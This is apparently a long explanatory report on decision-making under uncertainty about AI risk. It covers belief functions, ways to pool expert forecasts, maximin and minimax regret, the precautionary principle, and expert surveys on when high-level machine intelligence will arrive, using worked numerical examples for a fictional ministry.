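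Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from the organisation that published Ord's essay, tries to estimate some of these quantities. It compares a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one in which this happens in 2035. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more in the later case, mainly because a sudden early transition is more likely to leave a few people with extreme power. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. The note finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve this larger cut, but funders probably wouldn't, because large sums take years to spend well. The percentages are guesses, but the reasoning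 suggests that the reply to Ord is right only for some people.

A government can divide its work between preparing for short AI timelines and preparing for long ones. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord compares this to the situation of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because there may be no time for anything else, but it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava.

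### Sets of probabilities

A wide distribution over dates still gives one exact probability for every yes-or-no question, such as Ord's 1 in 5 for the next five years. When the question is whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe, the uncertainty can't be spread over dates. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 19% has to report 10%, the same as someone who is sure it is 10%.

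A set of probabilities distinguishes the two. If one adviser gives a 10% chance of transformative AI within five years and another gives 60%, their average is 35%, which neither of them believes. The ministry can instead keep both advisers' distributions and everything in between, and report a range of 10% to 60%. When new evidence arrives, the standard method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is to update every distribution in the set separately. A test result that is twice as likely if transformative AI will arrive within five years as if it won't doubles the odds at both ends, so 10% becomes 18% and 60% becomes 75%. This slightly widens the range, but ten independent results of this strength would bring both ends above 99%.

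But a person who starts with every probability between 0 and 1 will never learn anything this way, because however strong the evidence is, some probability in the set started close enough to zero to stay near it. The person has to exclude the extreme values first, and may have as little reason to set the lower limit at exactly 10% as to choose a single estimate.

New information can even turn an exact probability into a range, an effect that philosophers call dilation. A puzzle that the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1990) discusses in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* gives an example. A court will convict one of three prisoners, each with a 1/3 chance. Prisoner 1 asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will go free, and the jailer names prisoner 2. If prisoner 3 is the one the court will convict, the jailer had no choice. If it is prisoner 1, the jailer could have named either,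 and would have named prisoner 2 with some unknown probability q. Prisoner 1's chance of conviction is now

(q × 1/3) / (q × 1/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q),

which can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The range would be the same if the jailer had named prisoner 3, so prisoner 1 knows in advance that either answer will replace an exact 1/3 with a wide range. This is odd, but it has a sensible explanation, because the meaning of the answer depends on a habit of the jailer's that nobody knows. A ministry faces a similar problem when a company announces that its AI system passed a safety test, and nobody knows whether the company would have announced a failure.

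The range alone leaves out some of the information in the set. If the chance of an accident is between 10% and 60%, a safety rule that cuts it by a tenth lowers the chance under every distribution in the set. But the new range, 9% to 54%, overlaps the old one almost completely, so someone who compared only the ranges could not tell whether the rule helps.

Considering every probability in the set still doesn't settle other choices, such as the one about the licensing law, where the official could say only that the chance of arrival was between 2% and 30%. The philosopher Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities and has applied them to climate decisions, examined several rules for such cases and concluded that decisions under uncertainty this severe are inevitably difficult.

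### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for the US think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a method that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn explains it with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and want to know whether the next roll will show a star.

- At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. This is the belief.
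- Two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars. The plausibility is 4/6.
- If the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, a third of them have stars, which gives a probability of 1/3.

Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. The gap between them comes from the die's three unseen sides and would close if you turned the die over. Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet, [for, against, unassigned], whose parts add up to one, so the die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calls the unassigned part ignorance, although it does not include outcomes that nobody has thought of.

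Applied to AI, the triplet can distinguish people who report the same probability of catastrophe. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dividing the evidence for the claim by the total evidence for and against it. The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%, since 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) equals 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003). But an expert with the first triplet has made up their mind that a catastrophe is unlikely, while an expert with the second has hardly any evidence and gives a catastrophe a plausibility of 0.997.

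The result depends heavily on Lohn's formula, which assumes that the missing evidence would resemble the evidence so far. That is reasonable for a die with half its sides in view. It is much less so for an expert whose evidence makes up 0.4% of the total. One could instead split the unassigned part equally between the two outcomes:

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula | Probability with an equal split |
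|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

The formula does worst in the last row, where it converts modest evidence for a catastrophe, with none against it, into certainty that the catastrophe will happen. It would do the same if the evidence amounted to only 0.001. A footnote in Lohn's brief also compares the unassigned part to a starting probability of 0.5, which would give about 50% for the third triplet, not 25%. Choosing an established conversion doesn't settle which probability to use, since Cobb and Shenoy compared two of them and found that they lead to qualitatively different probabilities.

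Lohn also uses triplets to reinterpret a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Despite this 250-fold difference, both groups could assign the same belief, 0.0005, to a catastrophe. With Lohn's formula, [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives 0.1% and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. The groups would then disagree only about the case against a catastrophe and about how much they don't know.

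This possibility does not depend on the formula. With an equal split, the sceptics could have [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499], again with the same belief. Nobody asked the groups for the numbers that would show whether their beliefs matched, but Lohn doubts that they did. The concerned group cited cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, and the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so the concerned group probably had more evidence in favour and the sceptics more against.

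### Combining two experts

A ministry usually has several advisers, so it needs a way to combine their triplets. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and another is 20% confident. If both are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying each part of one by each part of the other gives

- both for: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
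- both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- in conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule throws away the conflict and rescales the rest so that it adds up to one. Belief is 0.03 / 0.71 ≈ 0.042, and plausibility is the same because nothing is unassigned. Yager's rule treats the conflict as a sign that the experts know less than they think, and adds it to the unassigned part. Belief is then 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. (The appendix to the brief twice misprints 0.03 as 0.003 in these sums, but its totals are correct.)

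The two experts may instead have meant that they don't know about the rest, which makes their triplets [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.20, 0, 0.80]. These don't conflict, and both rules give a belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. The same two statements can produce a belief of 0.03 or 0.32, depending on what the experts meant.

The rules agree much more closely when most of the weight is unassigned. An analyst who considers each expert only 30% reliable would multiply the first two parts of each original triplet by 0.3 and move the remainder to the third, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Belief is then about 0.08 under either rule, and plausibility is 0.58 under Dempster's and 0.59 under Yager's.

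Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. Dempster's rule can therefore turn 15% and 20% into 4.2%, lower than either, because it counts each expert's doubts as a separate reason to doubt. But AI experts have mostly read the same papers. For people who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the experts' values for each part and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the two experts with nothing unassigned, it gives about 17%. The answer thus differs fourfold depending on whether the experts drew on separate evidence, which a ministry would have to find out before choosing a rule.

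### Absurd certainties and vanishing ignorance

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, and the R Project's *Zadeh Example* works through the numbers. One doctor assigns a patient a weight of 0.99 for meningitis and 0.01 for a brain tumour. A second assigns 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else and divides 0.0001 by itself, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

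Yager's rule avoids this by leaving 0.9999 of the weight unassigned, so the doctors learn almost nothing from it. Dempster's rule fails here partly because each doctor gave exactly zero to the other's favourite diagnosis, and multiplying ordinary probabilities would produce the same result. If each doctor moved just 0.01 from their favourite diagnosis to the unassigned part, Dempster's rule would give the tumour a belief of 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion 49% each. That answer is sensible, but a rule whose answer swings from 100% to 1.5% after such a small change is hard to rely on. A ministry could face the same problem if two advisers each feared a different kind of AI disaster and completely ruled out the other's.

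Pearl's criticism is more fundamental. He interprets belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which can differ from the probability that the claim is true. To show the difference, he imagines that Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his belief in winning is zero because neither result of the toss would guarantee the money. Learning which sandwich Mary made would raise his belief to 1/2, whether it was ham or turkey. Someone who acted on belief alone might therefore pay to find out, although the answer would not change the chance of winning. Similarly, a ministry might commission a study that would raise its belief in a danger by the same amount whatever the study found.

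The prisoner puzzle shows a related fault. After the jailer's answer, a set of probabilities puts prisoner 1's chance of conviction between 0 and 1/2, whereas Dempster's rule makes belief and plausibility both exactly 1/2, as if the prisoner now knew how the jailer chooses. A method for recording ignorance should not remove it when nobody has learned anything about its source.

Beliefs and plausibilities cannot represent some simple states of knowledge. Suppose that three companies are racing to build an advanced AI system, that one of them will succeed first, and that none has more than an even chance of doing so. A set of probabilities can represent this. With beliefs and plausibilities, each company would need a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1/2, so each pair of companies would need a weight of 1/2. The weights of the three pairs would then add up to 1.5, but the total must be 1.

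Conditional forecasts also cause trouble. Someone might think a safety law is 90% likely to pass if the government changes and 70% likely if it doesn't, so the overall chance must be between 70% and 90%. The usual way of encoding such rules treats the law as sure to pass only when both rules hold, so belief is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, which is below that range. This is a serious fault for policy because many AI forecasts depend on conditions of this kind.

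Lohn quotes Pearl's praise for belief functions as a rich language for describing evidence, but Pearl adds in the next sentence that the methods for combining the evidence cannot use this richness. Pearl thinks the most natural role for belief functions is to record evidence before someone converts it into ordinary probabilities and makes a decision. Lohn wants to use them in much the same way, so the advice to ask about evidence on both sides still holds even if one distrusts the rules for combining it.

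Lohn concedes that the new numbers may be no more accurate than probabilities. People have had more practice at estimating probabilities, and an expert who can only guess at the chance of a catastrophe may also be guessing at the strength of the evidence. But it may be easier to judge how reliable a source is than whether its claim is true, as with a witness in court. Lohn mainly aims to communicate uncertainty better. Showing which kind of number is more accurate would take many AI catastrophes, which Lohn hopes will never happen.

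Lohn also expects that high plausibilities may lead governments to act more aggressively. Plausibility alone would be a poor reason to do so, because a danger that nobody has studied has the triplet [0, 0, 1] and a plausibility of 1. A government guided by plausibility would therefore react most strongly to whatever it knew least about. Lohn's more modest practical advice is to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't. An expert who answers "weak" to both is telling the minister that research could still change the estimate a great deal. If the expert answers "strong" to both, the evidence conflicts, and the minister should ask why.

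## How the choice of policy changes with the decision rule

A minister needs a decision rule to get from experts' reports to a policy, however the experts express their uncertainty. Two ministers who believe the same experts can choose different policies because they use different rules.

### Three policies and their losses

Suppose a ministry fears that AI will soon (within five years) gain a dangerous ability, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The ministry can Wait (do nothing for now), Prepare (pay for vaccine research, inspectors and emergency plans) or Restrict (forbid companies to release their most capable models). The table gives fictional figures for the loss from each policy, in billions of dollars.

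| Policy | Ability arrives soon | Ability does not arrive soon |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 50 | 5 |
| Restrict | 30 | 40 |

Restrict costs more if the ability doesn't arrive, because it then keeps harmless products off the market.

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on one principle: one should reject any policy if another does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. This principle rules out none of the policies here, because each does better than each of the others in one of the two cases.

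### Expected loss

Let p be the chance that the ability arrives soon. Weighting each loss by its probability gives

- Wait: 100p
- Prepare: 50p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 45p
- Restrict: 30p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 10p.

Wait and Prepare have the same expected loss when 100p = 5 + 45p, so p = 1/11, or about 9%. Prepare and Restrict have the same expected loss when 5 + 45p = 40 − 10p, so p = 7/11, or about 64%. A minister who wants the lowest expected loss should Wait if p is below 9%, Prepare if it is between 9% and 64%, and Restrict if it is above 64%.

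The minister may not need an exact figure for p. Two advisers who put it at 15% and 60% disagree a good deal about AI, but they should both recommend Prepare. An adviser who puts it at 5% would recommend Wait, and one who puts it at 80% would recommend Restrict. If the minister averages those last two estimates to get 42.5%, the best policy is Prepare, which neither adviser recommended.

Mistakes about p also matter much less near a threshold. A minister who chooses Wait when p is really 12% has an expected loss of 12, compared with 10.4 for Prepare. If p is really 60%, the same choice has an expected loss of 60, compared with 32 for Prepare.

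### Rules that need no single probability

A minister who follows maximin chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The largest losses are 100 for Wait, 50 for Prepare and 40 for Restrict, so the minister chooses Restrict whatever the value of p.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for the case that occurs. If the ability arrives soon, Restrict is best, with a loss of 30, so the regrets are 70 for Wait, 20 for Prepare and 0 for Restrict. If it doesn't, Wait is best, and the regrets are 0, 5 and 40. The largest regrets are therefore 70, 20 and 40, and the rule picks Prepare, which has the smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a policy's largest regret as its greatest distance from the best available choice. People sometimes confuse the two rules, but they can pick different policies, as they do here.

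A minister with no idea about p could also give both cases equal weight, which amounts to setting p at 50%.

The last rule is for a minister who has a range of probabilities, like the official who could say only that the chance of arrival was between 2% and 30%. The minister finds the highest expected loss in the range for each policy and picks the policy for which this is lowest. The highest expected loss comes at p = 30% for Wait and Prepare, and at p = 2% for Restrict.

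| Rule | Wait | Prepare | Restrict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, p = 5% | 5 | 7.25 | 39.5 | Wait |
| Expected loss, p = 80% | 80 | 41 | 32 | Restrict |
| Maximin (largest loss) | 100 | 50 | 40 | Restrict |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 70 | 20 | 40 | Prepare |
| Equal weights | 50 | 27.5 | 35 | Prepare |
| Worst-case expectation, p from 2% to 30% | 30 | 18.5 | 39.8 | Prepare |

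Three of the four rules that don't need a single p lead to Prepare, but this isn't evidence for Prepare, because different losses would have given a different pattern. The same figures can also illustrate a weakness in each rule.

Maximin compares policies only by their largest possible loss. If p were known to be 1%, the expected loss would be 39.9 for Restrict and 1 for Wait, but Restrict would still be the maximin choice.

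The choice under minimax regret depends on which policies are being considered. Suppose we add a fourth policy, a complete halt to AI development, with a loss of 0 if the ability would have arrived soon and 100 if it wouldn't. The lowest possible loss if the ability arrives soon falls from 30 to 0, so the largest regrets become 100 for Wait, 50 for Prepare, 40 for Restrict and 100 for the halt. Restrict now has the smallest, so it replaces Prepare as the choice. A lobbyist could therefore move a minister who uses this rule from Prepare to Restrict by proposing a halt that the minister will never choose.

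If all cases get equal weight, the best policy can depend on how the ministry divides them up. If it lists "arrives soon in an American company" and "arrives soon elsewhere" separately, early arrival gets two thirds of the weight instead of half, and the best policy changes from Prepare to Restrict. Sunstein rejects equal weights as arbitrary.

The range from 2% to 30% rules out Restrict, which does not have the lowest expected loss for any value of p in the range. Wait has the lowest expected loss for some values and Prepare for others, so choosing between them requires a further rule. One candidate is worst-case expectation, which selects Prepare. This choice is fairly stable, since with the lower limit at 2% it changes only when the upper limit reaches 77%. If the range runs from 0 to 100%, the rule becomes the same as maximin.

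The rule is also less cautious than it sounds, because it guards against not knowing the odds rather than against disaster. The forum post *Knightian uncertainty* objects that someone who follows it will take huge gambles as long as the odds are known. If the ministry knew that p was exactly 9%, Wait would have an expected loss of 9 and Prepare 9.05, so the rule would choose Wait and accept a 9% chance of losing 100.

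### A case nobody had listed

So far the ministry has assumed that it knows everything that could happen. But frontier AI (the most capable systems) may cause harms that nobody has yet imagined. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that risk analysts must therefore consider scenarios that have no precedent and are absent from the policy debate.

In one such scenario, the restriction might make things worse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain how. If only a few companies may supply powerful AI, thousands of products will depend on the same models, and an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit it everywhere, as computer worms did in the 2000s when most machines ran Microsoft Windows. Only those companies' own researchers would have the access needed to study the models' dangers. If someone leaked or stole a model, a society that had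 relied on the restriction would have few other defences.

Suppose the ministry adds this to its list.

| Policy | Arrives soon | Does not arrive soon | Restriction backfires | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Prepare | 50 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Restrict | 30 | 40 | 120 | 120 |

Maximin now leads to Prepare instead of Restrict. Someone else might then point out that vaccine research requires laboratories to keep dangerous germs, which could escape. If the losses in that case were 10 for Wait, 130 for Prepare and 20 for Restrict, their largest losses across all cases would be 100, 130 and 120, and maximin would lead to Wait.

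The same rule has now given the minister three different answers, although the minister has learned nothing about how likely any of the cases is. The result of a worst-case rule depends on which cases are listed, so whoever writes the list can often decide the result. Minimax regret has the same weakness. Its recommendation is still Prepare when the ministry adds the backfiring restriction, and changes to Wait only when the ministry adds the escaped germ.

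Expected loss also depends on which cases are listed, but an omitted case matters only in proportion to its probability. A minister who puts p at 70% prefers Restrict, which has an expected loss of 33, to Prepare, which has one of 36.5. If the restriction has a probability q of backfiring, and the probabilities of the other two cases shrink in proportion, Prepare becomes the better policy when 105q > 3.5(1 − q), or when q is above about 3.2%. A q of one in a million would not change this minister's choice, but it would reverse the choice of a minister who followed maximin.

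The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin for some environmental decisions, but requires that only realistic cases be considered. As Sunstein notes, calling a case unrealistic means making a rough judgment of its probability, so even users of maximin cannot avoid probabilities entirely.

Economists have begun to look for decision rules that allow for cases missing from the list. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give each case a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list, instead of simply including or excluding it. They also give a weight to a "residual" case that stands for everything nobody has thought of. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1. Since nobody can know what each policy would lose in the residual case, they propose setting limits on how much better or worse one policy could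 do than another.

In the example, a weight of 0.7 on early arrival and 0.3 on no early arrival again puts Restrict ahead of Prepare by 3.5. Suppose the ministry thinks that in the residual case, where something surprising happens, Restrict could do anything from 105 worse than Prepare to 20 better. If the residual case has a weight of 0.03, it can reduce the lead by at most 3.15, and Restrict remains the better policy. If it has a weight of 0.1, it could reduce the lead by up to 10.5 or increase it by up to 2, and the ministry can no longer say which policy is better.

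The method shows when ignorance matters, but choosing the weights still takes judgment. A minister who can't estimate p may find it just as hard to choose a weight for the unimaginable, and Dominitz and Manski say they don't yet know whether real decision-makers will find such weights useful. They extend expected value and minimax regret with these weights but give up on doing the same for maximin. If one records outcomes as benefits instead of losses, a case with a weight of zero gives every policy a score of zero. Under maximin, that zero counts as each policy's worst outcome, so all the policies tie because of a case that everyone considers impossible.

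### When a worst-case rule makes sense

As Sunstein sets out, the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin reasonable when the person choosing can't put trustworthy probabilities on the outcomes, cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Rawls called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances that works best when all three conditions hold strongly.

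Gardiner builds a precautionary principle on these conditions and illustrates it with two options. Under the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. Under the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, choosing the first for another $50 would be foolhardy.

One of the four objections Sunstein considers is that the argument is trivial, since people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they lose almost nothing by doing so. But real precautions are expensive, and eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean giving up very large gains in money, health and safety, so Rawls's second condition rarely holds.

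Economists have also objected that only an infinitely cautious person would follow maximin. Such a person would turn down a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life because of a tiny chance of a terrible one. Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown, and this example gives them. The objection does hold when the probability of the worst outcome is known to be below some small limit.

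Other economists, including Milton Friedman, follow Savage in inferring probabilities from people's choices, and so deny that people ever lack probabilities to act on. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from how his Labradors react to cars and strange noises, but this hardly shows that the dogs know those probabilities.

Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually put bounds on a probability, even if they are wide. But he thinks we are living with some exceptions, and that AI may be one.

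For these cases Sunstein replaces Rawls's conditions with two questions: how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what one would lose by avoiding it. A regulator can often answer both without knowing any probabilities. Suppose a new technology would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Under maximin, the regulator would ban it, but a country can easily afford to lose $10 million a year, so a ban would make little sense.

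The same questions apply to the ministry's original table. Moving from Wait to Prepare adds 5 to the loss if the ability doesn't arrive, but cuts the worst loss from 100 to 50. Rawls and Gardiner had this kind of trade in mind. Moving from Prepare to Restrict adds another 35 to that loss and cuts the worst loss only from 50 to 40. A minister who accepts Sunstein's test would therefore probably stop at Prepare, unless a loss of 50 would be ruinous and a loss of 40 bearable.

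A government also faces more than one danger. Sunstein imagines a society with ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser dangers, some of them 90% likely. A society that followed maximin might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the likely dangers. An AI ministry that treats each imaginable misuse as a separate worst case could exhaust its budget in the same way.

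In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general because it would probably reduce people's well-being, though he allowed exceptions. The later article keeps this view but ends more sympathetically. Sunstein considers strong protective measures reasonable, including for AI, when a catastrophe of unknown probability is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if the measures later turn out to have been excessive.

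### The precautionary principle

Governments have long called this attitude the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known statements of it. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists agreed on in 1998, goes further, saying that people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that those who propose an activity must carry the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put that burden on those who want to restrict AI.

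Critics say that the Rio version of the precautionary principle is trivial, because hardly anyone demands complete certainty. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that this version rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever probabilities are missing, including ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That restriction matters for AI, because a ministry that waited for well-founded probabilities might never act.

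People who accept the precautionary principle disagree about which decision rule it implies. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding a chemical may save it, may make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or may fail to save it. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the chemical's harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome with treatment is −17, if the lake dies despite it, and the worst without treatment is −12. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, but minimax regret favors treating it, because the largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without. Hansson considers leaving it alone the precautionary choice. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits. Two officials who both consider themselves precautionary could likewise disagree about whether to try an AI safety measure that might not work.

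### Catastrophes on both sides

A more serious objection to the precautionary principle is that it can forbid every option. Sunstein argues that if a possible danger is enough to require regulation, and regulation may itself be dangerous, the principle allows a government neither to regulate nor to refrain from regulating. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that the principle applies only to severe threats and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. They accept that a precaution must not leave people in greater danger overall.

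The precautionary principle favours the safer option, but it can't settle which option is safer, and with AI that is hard to say. Dominitz and Manski interpret the principle as an assumption that surprises will mostly hurt one of the options. In climate policy, one can make a fair case that this option is slow reduction of emissions and that rapid reduction is the safe one. People who fear losing control of AI think unrestricted development is the option exposed to bad surprises, while Narayanan and Kapoor think restriction is.

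Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that doing without superintelligence would also be a catastrophe. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette. In the simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it they would have about 1,400 years, the life expectancy of someone whose risk of dying stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, building it at once rather than never raises life expectancy when

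(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed benefit. It would fall to 33% if superintelligence extended the average remaining life only to 60 years. When Bostrom allows for delay and for safety research that lowers the risk in the meantime, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's conclusion accelerationist but points out that Bostrom has not come to think extinction unlikely; the conclusion results from the size of the possible gain.

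A ministry that agreed with Bostrom would have to change its table. If restriction delayed a cure for ageing, the loss from Restrict when the dangerous ability doesn't arrive might be 400 instead of 40. Restrict would then have the lowest expected loss only if p were above 95%, and maximin would lead to Prepare.

### Irreversible harm

Defenders of precaution reply that people can recover from only one of the two kinds of mistake. A government that restricts AI unnecessarily can repeal the law and companies can resume their work, but if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the policy. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon makes a similar argument about climate change, comparing money wasted on unnecessary precautions with a world in which people could barely survive. She adds that we shouldn't impose on future generations conditions we could not accept ourselves.

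Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, they say, it obliges states to regulate AI before it is proved to threaten human survival. They accept that scientists disagree about whether the threat exists and that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

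Many defenders of the precautionary principle limit it to extreme cases, which also protects it from the objection that it forbids everything. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, observe that philosophers increasingly advocate the principle only for possible catastrophes. LSE's *Risky Business* describes a version by Read and colleagues in which the principle determines the decision only if the harm could spread through a whole system and cause total, irreversible ruin. Extinction caused by AI would meet this test, but harm from a chatbot's bad medical advice wouldn't.

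The ministry can take irreversible harm seriously without using maximin, by assigning larger losses to it. Suppose it decides that the harm from early arrival would be permanent, and multiplies all three losses in that column by ten, to 1,000 for Wait, 500 for Prepare and 300 for Restrict. Wait then has the lowest expected loss only if p is below 1%, and Restrict has a lower expected loss than Prepare once p exceeds about 15%, instead of 64%. Minimax regret also switches to Restrict, as does worst-case expectation over the range of p from 2% to 30%.

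This makes sense of some statements that can sound like a refusal to consider trade-offs. In the 80000_Hours (2026) interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable. With the larger losses, a minister who minimizes expected loss would also reject Wait once p passed 1%. But between 1% and 15% the minister would choose Prepare, so rejecting a 1% risk doesn't by itself justify a ban. Bengio himself concluded that researchers should try several technical approaches to safety at once.

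The argument also depends on whether restriction works. In a second essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so limits on a few companies may gain very little time. They recommend spending on defences that work wherever an attack comes from, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software in hospitals and power grids. If Restrict gained only a few months, its loss from early arrival might be 45 instead of the 30 in the original table. It would then have the lowest expected loss only when p was above 87.5%. Restrict would still be the maximin choice, because 45 is less than 50.

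Restriction may not be fully reversible either. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each new model would justify further controls, until governments had permanent power over what people may build and publish. If a backfiring restriction could do permanent damage, and we multiply its losses by ten as well, Restrict's worst loss is 1,200 and Prepare's is 500, so Prepare is again the maximin choice. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to restrict only if the harm AI might do is harder to undo than the harm restriction might do.

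Extinction is very likely harder to reverse than bad government, since people can overthrow or outlive a bad government. But the patients Bostrom describes can't recover from a delay if they die before it ends. Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and notes that counting all possible future generations can make even a very long delay worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. Ministers who agree about every probability and use the same decision rule may still choose different policies because they disagree about how much future people count. A minister who supports a restriction can make it easier to reverse by giving it an expiry date, or by having it take effect only after an agreed warning sign, but neither will restore the lives or benefits lost while it was in force.

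## What surveys of experts show

A ministry that needs a value for p, the chance that some AI ability arrives soon, can ask people who work on AI. An early survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), found that the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Later surveys have included many more people. In some, researchers also worded the same question in several ways or questioned the same people again after a few months, so readers can check how much the answers depend on wording and timing.

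### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to judge when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

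*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces AI Impacts' fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after excluding replies from people it had invited by mistake.

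| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Distance from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

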